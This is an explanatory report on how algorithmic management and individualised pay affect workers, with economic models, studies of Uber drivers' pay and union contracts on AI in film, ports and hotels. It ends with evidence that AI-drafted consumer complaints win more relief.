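Algorithmic management is the use of software to do a manager's job. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of gig work in India, lists five features: the software monitors workers continuously, keeps assessing them, carries out its decisions automatically, replaces a human contact, and reveals little about how it works. Gig companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire and fire workers, assign tasks and set pay, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

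Milder versions are common in ordinary jobs. In a survey of nearly 1,300 American workers by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024), a research organisation, more than two-thirds reported automated monitoring. About a third reported that software managed their tasks or schedules.

The Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026) describes four steps by which data affects pay. Timekeeping and productivity tools record events such as clock-ins, breaks and performance flags. Payroll systems combine these records and link them to pay rules. The rules, or a statistical model, then edit hours, deduct breaks, determine who qualifies for a bonus or change the schedule. Finally, the results appear as wages. Some employers also buy "reliability" scores from outside companies, so information unrelated to the job can affect a worker's shifts.

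Workers usually see their pay slip but little of how their pay was decided. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study of workplace surveillance, describes a manager who tracked company vehicles by GPS without telling staff, believing that knowing would make them anxious. Workers in the study also reported that the systems wrongly flagged them. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* cites a company whose AI cameras penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off, which cost the drivers their bonuses. Errors like this reduce workers' pay and are hard to dispute when workers can't see how they happened.

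### Monitoring and efficiency wages

Closer monitoring can lower pay even if the employer learns nothing about what each worker would accept. Some employers pay an efficiency wage, meaning one above the going rate, because they can't watch the work closely. *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) gave the standard explanation. If a job pays no more than any other, and other jobs are easy to find, a worker who slacks and gets fired loses nothing, so the employer pays more to give the worker a reason not to slack.

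A one-period version of the argument is enough to show what monitoring does. Let e be the value to the worker of the effort saved by slacking, and q the probability that the employer catches and dismisses a slacker. Slacking saves e but risks losing the rent, w − b, with probability q. The worker therefore works properly only if q(w − b) is at least e, which means

w ≥ b + e/q.

If a worker could get 40 elsewhere, has an effort cost of 3, and faces a 10% chance of being caught shirking, the employer must pay 70 to make the effort worthwhile. If cameras and software raise that chance to 50%, a wage of 46 is enough. The worker does the same work and has the same alternatives, but the rent, or pay above what the worker could get elsewhere, falls from 30 to 6. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, poor monitoring also causes unemployment because it keeps wages too high for everyone to find work. Better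 monitoring should therefore create some jobs while lowering pay.

Evidence that monitoring improves workers' performance is mixed. In *Money or Monitoring*, Cai, Luo and Wang randomly varied signing bonuses and the intensity of monitoring among new hires at a Chinese car maker. Both raised output. Bonuses led people to work longer hours and quit less often, while monitoring improved the ratings their managers gave them. But in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, Kala and Lyons (2025) randomised digital surveillance in an online labour market and found no significant average effect. Output fell when nobody explained the policy to workers. Scientific American reports that a review of the research by the psychologist Cornelius König found little sign that electronic monitoring improves performance. If monitoring doesn't make slacking riskier, employers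 who rely on it to cut pay will get less work. These findings are about effort, and they don't show whether employers do cut pay once they have installed the software.

Employers may also pay well to avoid resentment, and AI could weaken that motive. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 382 people did repeated tasks under a human manager, an AI manager or both. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, but workers were no less motivated and felt no less fairly treated. They reacted less emotionally to a poor rating from an AI than to one from a person. People may be less tolerant of low pay when they have to rely on it for months to cover their rent.

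### Uber drivers' pay

*On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Dubal, 2023) draws on several years of ethnographic research among gig workers, and its term "algorithmic wage discrimination" is the best-known name for individualised pay. Dubal's shorter piece for the LPE Project, *The House Always Wins*, describes how people with the same skill, doing the same work for the same company at the same time, may earn different hourly pay. The radio station WFDD (2023) reports that when two brothers tested this by opening their Uber apps in the same room, they saw nearly identical jobs, but one brother was offered slightly more. Interviews and demonstrations like this show that pay differs, but not that the software has estimated the lowest pay any worker would accept.

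*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used 258 British Uber drivers' own records to analyse 1.5 million trips they made between 2016 and 2024. Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare, first 20% and later 25%, so drivers always earned more when the fare was higher. From February 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing", which sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

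In the following year, average pay fell from £22.20 to £19.06 an hour after inflation, before drivers' costs. Those figures count all the time a driver spends logged in and available. Uber prefers to count only time spent driving to a pickup or carrying a passenger, and by that measure pay fell much less, from £37.01 to £35.91. Most of the loss therefore came from longer waits between trips. Uber doesn't pay drivers for waiting, so adding drivers costs it almost nothing and makes each driver more reluctant to refuse a poorly paid trip.

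Uber's average cut stayed at 25%, as the company says, but its median cut rose to 29%. Uber took a larger share of expensive trips and sometimes lost money on others. The amount it kept per hour of driving, before its own costs, rose by 38% to £11.70. Of the 114 drivers with records for the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing, because passenger demand and the number of drivers changed at the same time. The volunteers may also have had more trouble with Uber than most of its 100,000 British drivers. Uber's higher median cut is easier to attribute to dynamic pricing, because the old system fixed the company's share.

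The study gives only weak evidence that Uber pays each driver as little as that driver would accept. Uber's chief executive told investors that the aim was "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", using drivers' preferences and behaviour. But a model trained on details of trips in 2023, such as distance, duration and time of day, explained 89% of the variation in pay in 2024. That leaves limited room for pay to depend on the driver, although the unexplained variation could include a personal discount of a few per cent. Drivers who accepted more of the trips they were offered also tended to do slightly better under dynamic pricing, whereas a system that treated acceptance as a sign that a driver would work for less should have paid them less.

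Newcomers' pay fits the theory better. British drivers who joined after the change earned higher rates than established drivers. In *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, an interviewee says that Indian gig workers often complain that new recruits get more orders and better pay. A platform has to attract newcomers, while someone who has already bought a car for the job has fewer alternatives. The higher pay could also be an ordinary recruitment bonus.

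### Beyond ride-hailing

Individualised pay is probably spreading to other kinds of work, but researchers have studied the software for sale much more than what workers earn. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth brief examined 500 companies that sell AI for managing staff and judged 20 of them highly likely to enable this kind of pay. Nine of the 20 sold tools for use across many industries, five served customer service and four served health care. Sixteen connected their products directly to payroll or personnel systems, and most products didn't show workers the data or reasoning behind their pay. The brief names Intuit, Salesforce and Colgate-Palmolive among the employers using such tools. It infers the risk from what the products can do, so it doesn't establish that these employers set pay individually.

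Nursing apps ask workers for the lowest wage they will accept, so they don't need to estimate it. In *To Make New York More Affordable the Next Mayor Should Ban “Surveillance*, a piece by the American workers' rights group NELP, nurses on Clipboard Health and ShiftKey report reverse auctions, in which the lowest wage bid sets the pay. The hospital learns what wage each nurse would accept, while the nurses bid without knowing what the others need.

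### The case for algorithmic managers

Many gig workers value choosing their own hours, and someone caring for a child may have no other way to earn. Flexibility also lowers the minimum pay a person would accept. If it is worth 3 an hour to the first worker in the example, that worker's minimum falls from 12 to 9. Under a posted wage of 18, the worker keeps the whole benefit, but an employer making individual offers can pay 9, so the worker gains nothing from the flexibility.

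Software can also bring work to people whom managers overlook. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* credits it with opening up access to work in India, though workers there complain that it is opaque and unforgiving. An app that gives jobs to anyone who passes its checks leaves no room for a manager to favour friends or reject applicants because of their accent.

When an algorithm does discriminate, the discrimination may be easier to prove. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that an algorithm's outputs are reproducible, so investigators can measure its bias under controlled conditions, which they can't do with a manager's "holistic judgment". Uber's pay formula ignored gender, but research involving the company's chief economist found that women driving for Uber earned about 7% less than men, a gap that detailed records made measurable. The advantage Kim and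 Eisler describe depends on someone outside the company being able to test the algorithm.

Some monitoring directly protects workers. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth notes that tracking devices with panic buttons can help hotel housekeepers who face assault. An employer could use these devices and still set pay by a published formula.

### How workers use the same data

Workers can use pay data to learn what their employer already knows about how they are paid. In Britain and the European Union, data protection law lets people demand a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, made these requests for the drivers in the British study. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 disorganised files per driver, which few drivers could have interpreted alone. Researchers pooled the files and used timestamps to match payments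 to fares.

This method depends on the company's cooperation. One year of fares was missing because Uber had changed what a data field recorded, and companies often respond only after complaints to regulators or pressure from lawyers. Worker Info Exchange has nonetheless used the findings as evidence in its organising and policy work. In December 2024, Uber began showing British drivers its average weekly cut, though not its cut of each trip.

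American organisers collect pay records through volunteers. *FairFare* (2025) gathered 76,625 rides from 45 drivers and found that passengers paid $24.71 on average, while drivers received $13.60 before tips. Binns and colleagues report that the project influenced a Colorado law requiring platforms to show drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a trip. They also describe Shipt Calculator, a tool that lets delivery workers compare their pay. A union can sometimes force disclosure through a labour authority. In 2020 IBM's union in Japan complained that the company refused to explain how AI helped decide pay rises. A labour relations commission investigated, and IBM agreed in a settlement to reveal the 40 categories of data involved, according to Fordham Law News.

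Comparing offers raises workers' pay only if they can refuse low ones. If the three workers in the example compare offers and all refuse anything below 18, the employer has to pay 54 again. But if the first worker can't risk a day without income, that worker will still accept less, even knowing that a colleague earns 18. A London driver said drivers had agreed to dynamic pricing "because we do not have any other option".

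### Laws on algorithmic pay

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps. The EU's Platform Work Directive gives them the right to get information about automated systems, have a human review significant decisions, and contest decisions (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*). It also helps determine whether someone is an employee. Only four member states met the 2 December 2026 deadline to write the directive into national law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). They were Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). The rights in the directive help a driver dispute a suspension or an error, but they don't set a minimum price for a trip.

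In the United States, individualised pay is generally legal if it complies with minimum wage and anti-discrimination law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026) would have stopped employers from using personal characteristics, online behaviour or biometrics to set an individual's wage. Employers could still have varied pay by seniority or task if they disclosed how. The bill passed both chambers, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it on 2 June 2026. He objected that it was too broad and would punish lower prices as well as higher ones, according to Route Fifty's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026). A bill limited to wages would avoid the objection about prices. A Colorado committee also shelved a bill that would have capped ride-hailing companies' cut at 20% of the fare, according to the General Assembly's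 *Labor and Employment Summary of Major Legislation* (2026).

Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes four laws that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. One bars employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, and another restricts AI that infers workers' emotions. A third requires employers to disclose AI's role in mass layoffs, and the fourth generally prohibits surveillance in workplace bathrooms. None of the four limits individualised pay.

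A ban on individual offers isn't always the best protection for workers. The table below covers the same three workers, assuming that each adds 20 an hour.

| Rule | Pay offered | People hired | Workers' total rent | Employer's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual offers allowed | 12, 15, 18 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| Individual offers banned | 15 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Individual offers, minimum wage 15 | 15, 15, 18 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
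| Individual offers, minimum wage 18 | 18, 18, 18 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

In this example, a minimum wage of 15 gives workers as much rent as the ban and saves the third job. But a minimum above 20 would eliminate all three jobs, and lawmakers rarely know exactly what the work is worth. If each worker adds 30, the ban alone restores the wage of 18 for everyone.

A minimum wage protects gig workers only if it covers waiting time. In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability*, Dubal argues that Uber and Lyft could keep using personalised pay even if their drivers became employees, because American minimum wages are low and the law exempts some waiting time. California guarantees app drivers 120% of the local minimum wage, but not for the time they spend waiting for the app to send them a job. A worker-led study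 after that rule took effect found that Uber and Lyft drivers there earned $6.20 an hour.

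## What unions have won and lost in bargaining over AI

A strike works when the employer would lose more by waiting than by giving in. Suppose a union's demands would cost an employer $60 million over the life of a contract, and a strike would cost it $2 million a day in lost profit. If the workers can hold out for more than 30 days, the employer saves money by conceding at once. If the workers lose a total of $1 million a day in pay, they gain from any strike that wins the $60 million in less than 60 days. Both sides can calculate this in advance, so a credible threat often leads to a deal before anyone walks out.

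An employer can hold out longer if software can do part of the work during the strike. If the software preserves three-quarters of the profit, the strike costs the employer only $500,000 a day and would have to last 120 days before it cost more than conceding, by which time the workers will have given up. Even software too poor to replace them permanently can have this effect, because an employer might tolerate it for two months.

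AI can also reduce how long workers can afford to strike. Strikers often live on savings, strike pay and temporary work. If AI has taken over the temporary work, their money runs out sooner.

### Points that production cannot bypass

In November 2026 about 250 watchmen came close to striking at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. They make up about 2% of the workers at the busiest container port complex in the United States, but they control who and what enters the terminals. The employers estimated that a strike would disrupt terminals handling more than half of the ports' cargo, according to MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026). A raise of $20,000 a year for every watchman would cost $5 million a year, little compared with the cost of holding up that much cargo before the holidays. *More Than 110 Trade Groups Urge Deal* (Schuler, 2026)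 describes the pressure on both sides from businesses that depend on the ports. The two sides reached a deal without a strike, according to The Maritime Executive's *LA/Long Beach Terminals Reach Deal With Union Watchmen to Avoid Strike* (2026).

Workers whose jobs are hard to automate can still lack this kind of leverage. Software can't make a hotel bed, yet a strike against Marriott that began in 2018 lasted over 100 days. A hotel loses only part of its income during a strike because it can stay open while managers and temporary staff clean fewer rooms, whereas cargo has to pass through the watchmen's gates.

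Film and television writers have little leverage in the first weeks of a strike, because studios can keep releasing finished shows. Their 2023 strike lasted 148 days, according to Rutgers University. AI that drafts usable scripts would let studios wait longer. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts struck for only three days in 2024 before winning a large raise. The comparison is rough, because the demands differed and the dock strike began five weeks before a presidential election, when the government had its own reasons to want it over.

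### Hollywood writers and actors

The Writers Guild's 2023 contract required studios to tell writers when material given to them contained AI output, and barred studios from forcing writers to use AI tools, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*. The contract also set minimum staffing for writers' rooms.

In 2026 the Writers Guild of America (WGA) wanted writers to be paid when studios license their scripts to train AI. The two sides reached a deal after roughly three weeks of talks (Fortune, 2026). According to the union's summary, the contract keeps the 2023 protections and adds a requirement that studios notify the union of such licences. The union can then ask to discuss them, including any payment, but the studios don't have to pay. Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios*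 (2026) calls payment a key demand that the union did not win. The studios wanted looser staffing rules, but the writers kept the existing ones.

The writers did win at least $321 million in extra contributions to their health fund, including $280 million of new money from the companies. RedShark News suggests that they traded AI protections for it. The industry's slump could explain the weak AI terms equally well, because a studio that is making fewer shows loses less when writers stop work. The WGA blames the fund's troubles partly on a shrinking industry with fewer jobs, and *DGA Ratifies New 4-Year Deal Aimed at Protecting Jobs Amid Industry Slump* (Ray, 2026) reports that the directors' union settled amid the same "historic slump".

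The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, obtained more. Observers expected it to demand a "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. Under this tax, a production that used a synthetic performer would have paid a union fund what a human would have earned in the role. Studio sources told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*) that the tax was a nonstarter because synthetic performers were still hypothetical for them.

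Under the contract the union got instead, studios declare that they don't intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". They must first notify the union and bargain, and they must show that a digital replica of a real actor, who would have to consent and be paid, could not do the job as well. If a studio breaks these terms, the union can go to an arbitrator, who may award more than the actor would have earned. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the terms.

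The possibility of damages above the actor's pay can change a producer's decision. Suppose a synthetic performer saves a producer the $50,000 an actor would have cost, and the producer sees a 30% chance of losing an arbitration. If damages were capped at the actor's pay, the expected penalty would be $15,000 and the producer would use the synthetic performer. If the arbitrator might award $200,000, the expected penalty would be $60,000 and the producer would do better to hire the actor. But the contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so neither side can know the odds. The union's chief negotiator regards that uncertainty as a deterrent. He also expects the process to take about a month, which could disrupt a filming schedule.

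Another clause bars studios, during a strike, from using an actor's digital replica for anything that requires consent and that the actor could refuse to do in person. Without this rule, studios could continue production with replicas of the striking actors. The clause covers replicas of real actors, so it would not necessarily stop a studio from casting a wholly synthetic performer.

The actors' clause on AI training is about as weak as the writers'. It requires notice and discussion when a studio is paid to license performances to an unaffiliated company that trains a commercially available AI system. It would not apply if the studio trained its own system on the same performances.

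Over 90% of the actors who voted approved the contract, though only about 19% of eligible members took part, according to Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*. The studios had proposed a four-year term instead of the usual three, and SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) reports that the union agreed once the employers made it worthwhile. The extra year is a disadvantage for the union because unions rarely strike while a contract is in force, and by 2030 studios may have software that makes a strike much easier to withstand.

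### Dockworkers and port automation

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) had declared it would not accept any automation or semi-automation on the East and Gulf coasts, according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*. Its 45,000 members suspended their strike in October 2024 after employers agreed to raise pay by 62% over six years, which takes the top hourly rate from $39 to $63. Fortune (2025) reported that the two sides needed another three months to settle their dispute over automation.

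The final contract gives ports more freedom to introduce new technology, but they must hire workers when they do, and they cannot automate fully. The previous contract already prohibited fully automated terminals (S&P Global, 2023). The ILA therefore kept its most important protection, made some concessions on semi-automation and won a very large raise.

Under the contract described in FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval*, each yard crane of the main types must have at least one ILA worker, who can operate it remotely. The contract also bars AI from clerical work and lets the union request an audit of new technology. A violation can cost an employer $10,000 a day. A dockworker earns $126,000 a year at $63 an hour for 2,000 hours, so an employer that left one crane unstaffed could lose more in 13 days than it would save on wages in a year.

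The union's president described the contract as "full protections against automation", which overstates its protections. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* points out that a semi-automated crane with one added job still needs less human labour than a conventional one, and that in New Jersey the new jobs involve maintaining the equipment instead of operating it. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it has.

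Dockworkers could still have strong bargaining power with fewer members if cargo can't move without them. The ban on full automation matters more to that power than the number of jobs, because a terminal that runs without dockworkers can keep operating during a strike. West Coast dockworkers had allowed more automation in earlier contracts. In their next round of bargaining, they secured a set number of mechanics at automated terminals but had less success in offsetting the earlier concessions, according to S&P Global.

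### Hotel workers in UNITE HERE

Hotel and casino workers are closer to the disempowered groups than dockworkers are. In 2018 their union, UNITE HERE, sought contracts for nearly 100,000 hotel workers that would give it a right to negotiate over any future technology, instead of bargaining over each one separately. *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win* (Harrison, 2026) describes the resulting terms. Management must give up to six months' notice of a new technology, explain what it does and negotiate before introducing it. Jobs the technology creates stay in the union, employers pay for training, and displaced workers have a right to severance and recall.

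The clause covers technology that changes jobs as well as technology that eliminates them. One app set the order in which housekeepers cleaned rooms, so they had to push heavy carts back and forth along the same corridors. Las Vegas housekeepers gathered their own data and won back the right to plan their routes. When casinos installed automated drink dispensers, cocktail servers recorded the bartending work they still had to do. The union won its largest arbitration awards ever, and the machines were no longer worthwhile for the casinos.

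Technology clauses now cover about two-thirds of UNITE HERE's members, up from a quarter at the end of 2019. The account of these successes comes from the union's own report, retold by a sympathetic outlet, so it may leave out failures. Still, they are the best evidence that low-paid workers can influence how an employer uses software. When an employer must negotiate before deploying a new system, the union can delay it without striking, which gives the employer a reason to compromise.

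### Employers who refused to discuss AI

*Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026) describes two attempts by unions in British Columbia to bargain over AI. In talks that began in October 2025, the faculty union at the British Columbia Institute of Technology proposed adding AI to the contract's existing clause on technological change, creating a joint committee, and requiring disclosure of AI monitoring and human review of hiring and disciplinary decisions. The institute replied that AI was changing too fast for contract language. The union was unconvinced but did not think the issue was worth holding up a settlement, and the two sides ratified a contract without the proposed AI language. The province's teachers asked only for a committee, and their representative says employers refused to discuss it.

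Film crews in the same province show why the employers' argument is weak. IATSE Local 891, a union of about 10,000 artists and technicians, has a contract that defines AI, requires consultation before an AI tool is deployed and protects workers from liability if a tool they are told to use infringes copyright. It draws on contracts that American film crews won in 2023. The union's representative says the language "holds up" but needs updating. UNITE HERE's approach answers the employers better, because a right to negotiate over future technology doesn't depend on predicting it.

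Arbitration has also gone against unions. Ontario's hospital workers cannot legally strike, so an arbitration board sets the terms when talks fail. In August 2026 a board rejected a proposal to make hospitals give notice whenever they expected to use AI. The case covered 14,000 staff at 57 hospitals, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). These arbitrators usually try to set the terms that free bargaining would have produced, so they seldom grant a clause that few unions have won elsewhere.

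The board found the contract's existing clause on technological change broad enough to cover AI, so the union lost less than it seems. The union can cite that finding in a later dispute. But without the notice clause, it still has to find out for itself when a hospital is using AI.

### Which clauses unions can enforce

A union can enforce a clause most easily when it can see a violation and the penalty exceeds what the employer gains.

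| What the clause secures | Example | How enforceable it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Studios report when they license scripts for AI training | Weak: the union may never learn of a violation, and notice stops nothing |
| Consultation | Hotels negotiate before introducing technology | Moderate: the employer must wait and talk, but need not agree |
| Consent | From July 2027, new films need an actor's consent to dub with a replica | Strong for uses the public can see |
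| Job guarantee | One dockworker for each yard crane | Strong: the union can count workers and cranes |
| Share of the gains | Minimum pay and residuals for some digital replicas | Strong if the union can audit payments |
| Limits on monitoring | Studios may not use actors' fingerprints for unrelated purposes | Weak unless someone can inspect the employer's systems |

Consent requirements protect some performers more than others, even when they are enforceable. A star can refuse a digital replica and keep the part, but a background actor who needs the day's pay has much less to fall back on and will probably sign. Minimum pay helps the background actor more than consent does, because individuals can't bargain it away. The 2026 contract sets a minimum for replicas that a studio did not create itself, for which pay was previously negotiable.

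Dockworkers have an older way of sharing the gains from technology. Containers reduced their work, and employers pay them container royalties, a charge on containerised cargo. These payments last only as long as the union can defend them, so they are not a substitute for control over the docks.

Most workers have no union contract to enforce. In the United States the unionisation rate is 11.2%, less than a third of its 1950s level. The National Labor Relations Board, which oversees union organising, was set to reconsider many union-friendly precedents after the Senate confirmed two nominees to the board in August 2026, according to Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*.

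### Workers whose leverage AI has raised

Some workers should gain leverage because AI companies cannot expand without them. Electricians wiring a data centre do physical work that software can't, and if the centre opens late, expensive chips sit idle. Chip factory workers are in a similar position when customers are waiting for every chip. In both cases, the extra pay workers could demand is small compared with the cost of a delay. Workers at ports that handle AI equipment gain a little leverage too, since construction gear for data centres was part of the record cargo at Los Angeles and Long Beach before the watchmen's deadline.

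AI researchers can slow their employers in a race where months matter. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. A letter alone does an employer no harm, but the signatories would have much more leverage if they were prepared to stop work together. They would lose that leverage if automated researchers became as valuable to AI companies as Lifland and colleagues forecast for 2027.

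Few of these workers were disempowered before. AI has mostly added to the leverage of people who already had good alternatives, such as AI researchers, who are among the best-paid employees anywhere, and electricians, who have a licensed trade and plenty of other customers. Hotel housekeepers gained their leverage by organising, and AI did not make them harder to replace.

### The case for sectoral bargaining

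In sectoral bargaining, one or more unions negotiate with many employers at once, and the agreement covers every workplace in an industry or region. This is common in Europe. Bargaining with a single employer at a single workplace is the default under American law, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Sectoral bargaining FAQ*. Unions can propose to bargain with several employers together but cannot insist on it.

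The strongest American contracts on AI and automation come from industries where employers largely bargain as a group. One alliance represents the Hollywood studios, and another represents the employers at some 35 ports from Maine to the Gulf. A studio that agrees to pay for digital replicas of actors knows that its main rivals will have to pay too. A hotel that accepts costly rules on its own may lose guests to one that doesn't, and its workers know they could lose their jobs if they push too hard.

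A sectoral agreement also improves each worker's fallback. If every hotel in a city has to pay a decent minimum, a housekeeper who quits one hotel can earn that minimum at another. Since a better fallback helps workers with a small β most, this could help low-paid workers more than better negotiators would.

Automation is another reason to bargain across an industry. A voluntary pact cannot curb the excess automation described in *The AI Layoff Trap*, but a binding agreement could, by charging every firm for each job it automates, much as the Tilly Tax would have done. In the paper's example, the right charge is 31.5 for a worker who costs 100. A Tilly Tax would have charged the full 100, which would have blocked even worthwhile automation.

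Several organisations drew similar conclusions in 2026. Harvard's Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2026) published a model state law that describes employer-by-employer bargaining as badly suited to industry-wide challenges such as AI. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues that high union membership alone is sometimes not enough. States cannot easily act on this, because federal labour law overrides most state rules on private-sector bargaining. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* therefore recommends that Congress lift that restriction for multi-employer bargaining over AI.

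Some states use standards boards, on which workers, employers and officials set or recommend rules for an industry. OnLabor's *Building Worker Power in a Precarious Federal Landscape* cites California's board for fast food and Minnesota's for nursing homes. Boards can help workers who have no union, but officials usually choose the members, so a change of government can change whom the boards favour.

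### The case against

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that sector-wide wage laws raise labour costs for an entire industry. Such laws are meant to do this, but the objection has force where machines are close substitutes for workers. If a machine can do a job for 75, an industry-wide minimum wage of 70 protects workers from the threat of automation, because hiring a person is still cheaper. A minimum of 80 gives every employer in the industry a reason to automate at the same time. Under firm-by-firm bargaining, a wage set too high would give only one employer that reason.

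Unions can prevent that by also restricting automation, but customers may then bear the cost. Port operators say American ports are falling behind more automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore (Fortune, 2025). If automation would make shipping cheaper, the dockworkers' rules raise prices for people much poorer than a worker on $63 an hour. The loss may be smaller than employers imply, since Acemoglu and Restrepo found that much of the gain from past automation was wasted by replacing workers who were paid well above what they could earn elsewhere. Their estimate covers the whole economy, though, and ports may differ.

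Unions can also favour established members over newcomers. The writers' health deal raises the annual earnings needed for coverage from $46,759 to $53,773 in July 2027. Part of the increase follows the rise in minimum pay, but some of the lowest earners will lose coverage, while the fund becomes safer for everyone else. Rules that protect existing jobs can also leave fewer openings for young people, whom firms already seem less willing to hire in occupations exposed to AI.

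Sectoral agreements can reduce this problem because they cover people who never joined the union. The Economic Policy Institute admits that most workers then get the benefits without paying dues or taking part, and that a union with few active members can lose what it won. To deal with this in Britain, IPPR's *Strike while AI is hot* proposes a levy that would give every worker money to spend on union membership, legal help or training.

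App-based drivers will be an early test. Massachusetts in 2024 and California in 2026 passed laws that let drivers bargain statewide. Companies must give the state their drivers' contact details, and a union that signs up 5 to 10% of drivers, depending on the law, gets the list. A union that signs up 25 to 50% can represent all the drivers, and any agreement it reaches binds every company once the state approves it. Massachusetts certified a union in May 2026. It covers 70,000 workers, according to *Why States Are the Key to the Modern Labor Movement* (Block and Sachs, 2026).

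Drivers could use this right to seek pay for waiting time, which would help them more than another disclosure rule. But Uber would lose money by delaying a deal only if drivers stayed off the app together, and driverless taxis would weaken even a well-supported strike.

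## AI as a representative for the weaker party

People often give up disputes with large institutions because fighting would cost more than they could expect to win. Suppose a bank wrongly charges a customer $400. The customer would have a 60% chance of winning a formal dispute, so the claim is worth $240 on average, but pursuing it would cost $250 in fees and lost time. The bank can therefore refuse a refund and expect the customer to drop the claim.

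If AI cuts the customer's cost to $40, the customer's fallback rises to $200, the expected net gain from fighting on. If the customer fights, the bank loses $240 on average and spends another $100 handling the case, so it does better to settle for anything up to $340. If the two sides split the difference, the customer gets $270. The customer's threat to continue is now credible, even though the law and the facts are the same.

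The strongest argument that AI helps people with little bargaining power is that it can represent them. Well-off people could always pay someone to draft their letters, look up the rules and keep pressing their case after the first refusal. AI does all of this for very little money, and people can use it without a union or a lawyer.

### Complaints against financial companies

The best evidence comes from complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency that requires companies to respond. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) analysed 1,134,512 complaints filed between March 2015 and March 2024. It counted a complaint as probably AI-written only if a commercial detection program reported at least 99% confidence. The share of such complaints rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to 9.8% by March 2024.

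After ChatGPT's release, companies gave relief, such as money or easier loan terms, in 49.3% of the complaints that AI had probably written and 39.9% of those that people had probably written themselves. The gap of 9.4 percentage points doesn't measure the effect of AI, because people who use AI may differ from people who don't.

To deal with this, Shin and colleagues used instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether people use AI but should have no other effect on the outcome. They used the share of households with internet access and the share of residents who spoke a language other than English at home in the complainant's zip code, both measured before ChatGPT existed. AI use was higher where either share was higher. From these differences between places, they estimated that using AI raised the chance that the company would grant relief by 6.9 percentage points, with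 a margin of error of 2 points.

They also ran three experiments with 1,010 people, who imagined that they handled complaints for a company. Each person read five complaints and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer money. ChatGPT had edited some of the complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional, without changing the facts. The edits raised ratings by about 0.3 points, both in a general sample and among people who had worked in finance. In the third experiment, the edited complaints were at most as long as the originals, and ratings rose by 0.17 points.

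Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from wording alone. This helps people who have a good case but write badly. It also implies that companies had been judging complaints partly by how well they were written.

### Is AI an equaliser?

The estimate of 6.9 points is right only if a zip code's internet access and home languages affect relief solely through AI use. Shin and colleagues tested this on 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT's release. Neither internet access nor home languages predicted relief in those complaints, which supports the assumption.

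This test can't detect changes that arrived along with ChatGPT. AI may have encouraged people to complain who otherwise wouldn't have, and many of them may have lived in zip codes where AI use was high. If their cases were unusually strong, relief would have risen there even if better wording made no difference. Shin and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and the experiments partly address it by holding the facts constant. But the participants had no money at stake, so the experiments are better evidence that AI helps than of how much it helps.

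Shin and colleagues also conclude that AI acts as an "equalizer". Among people who looked similar in the data, AI users had hidden characteristics that made relief less likely, which fits the idea that people who struggle to write a complaint are the most likely to seek help. However, the unadjusted gap of 9.4 points is larger than the estimated effect of 6.9, which suggests that AI users also had some visible advantages, such as the type of complaint they made. Because the study estimates one average effect for all users, it shows that people at a disadvantage used AI more, but not that they gained more from each use.

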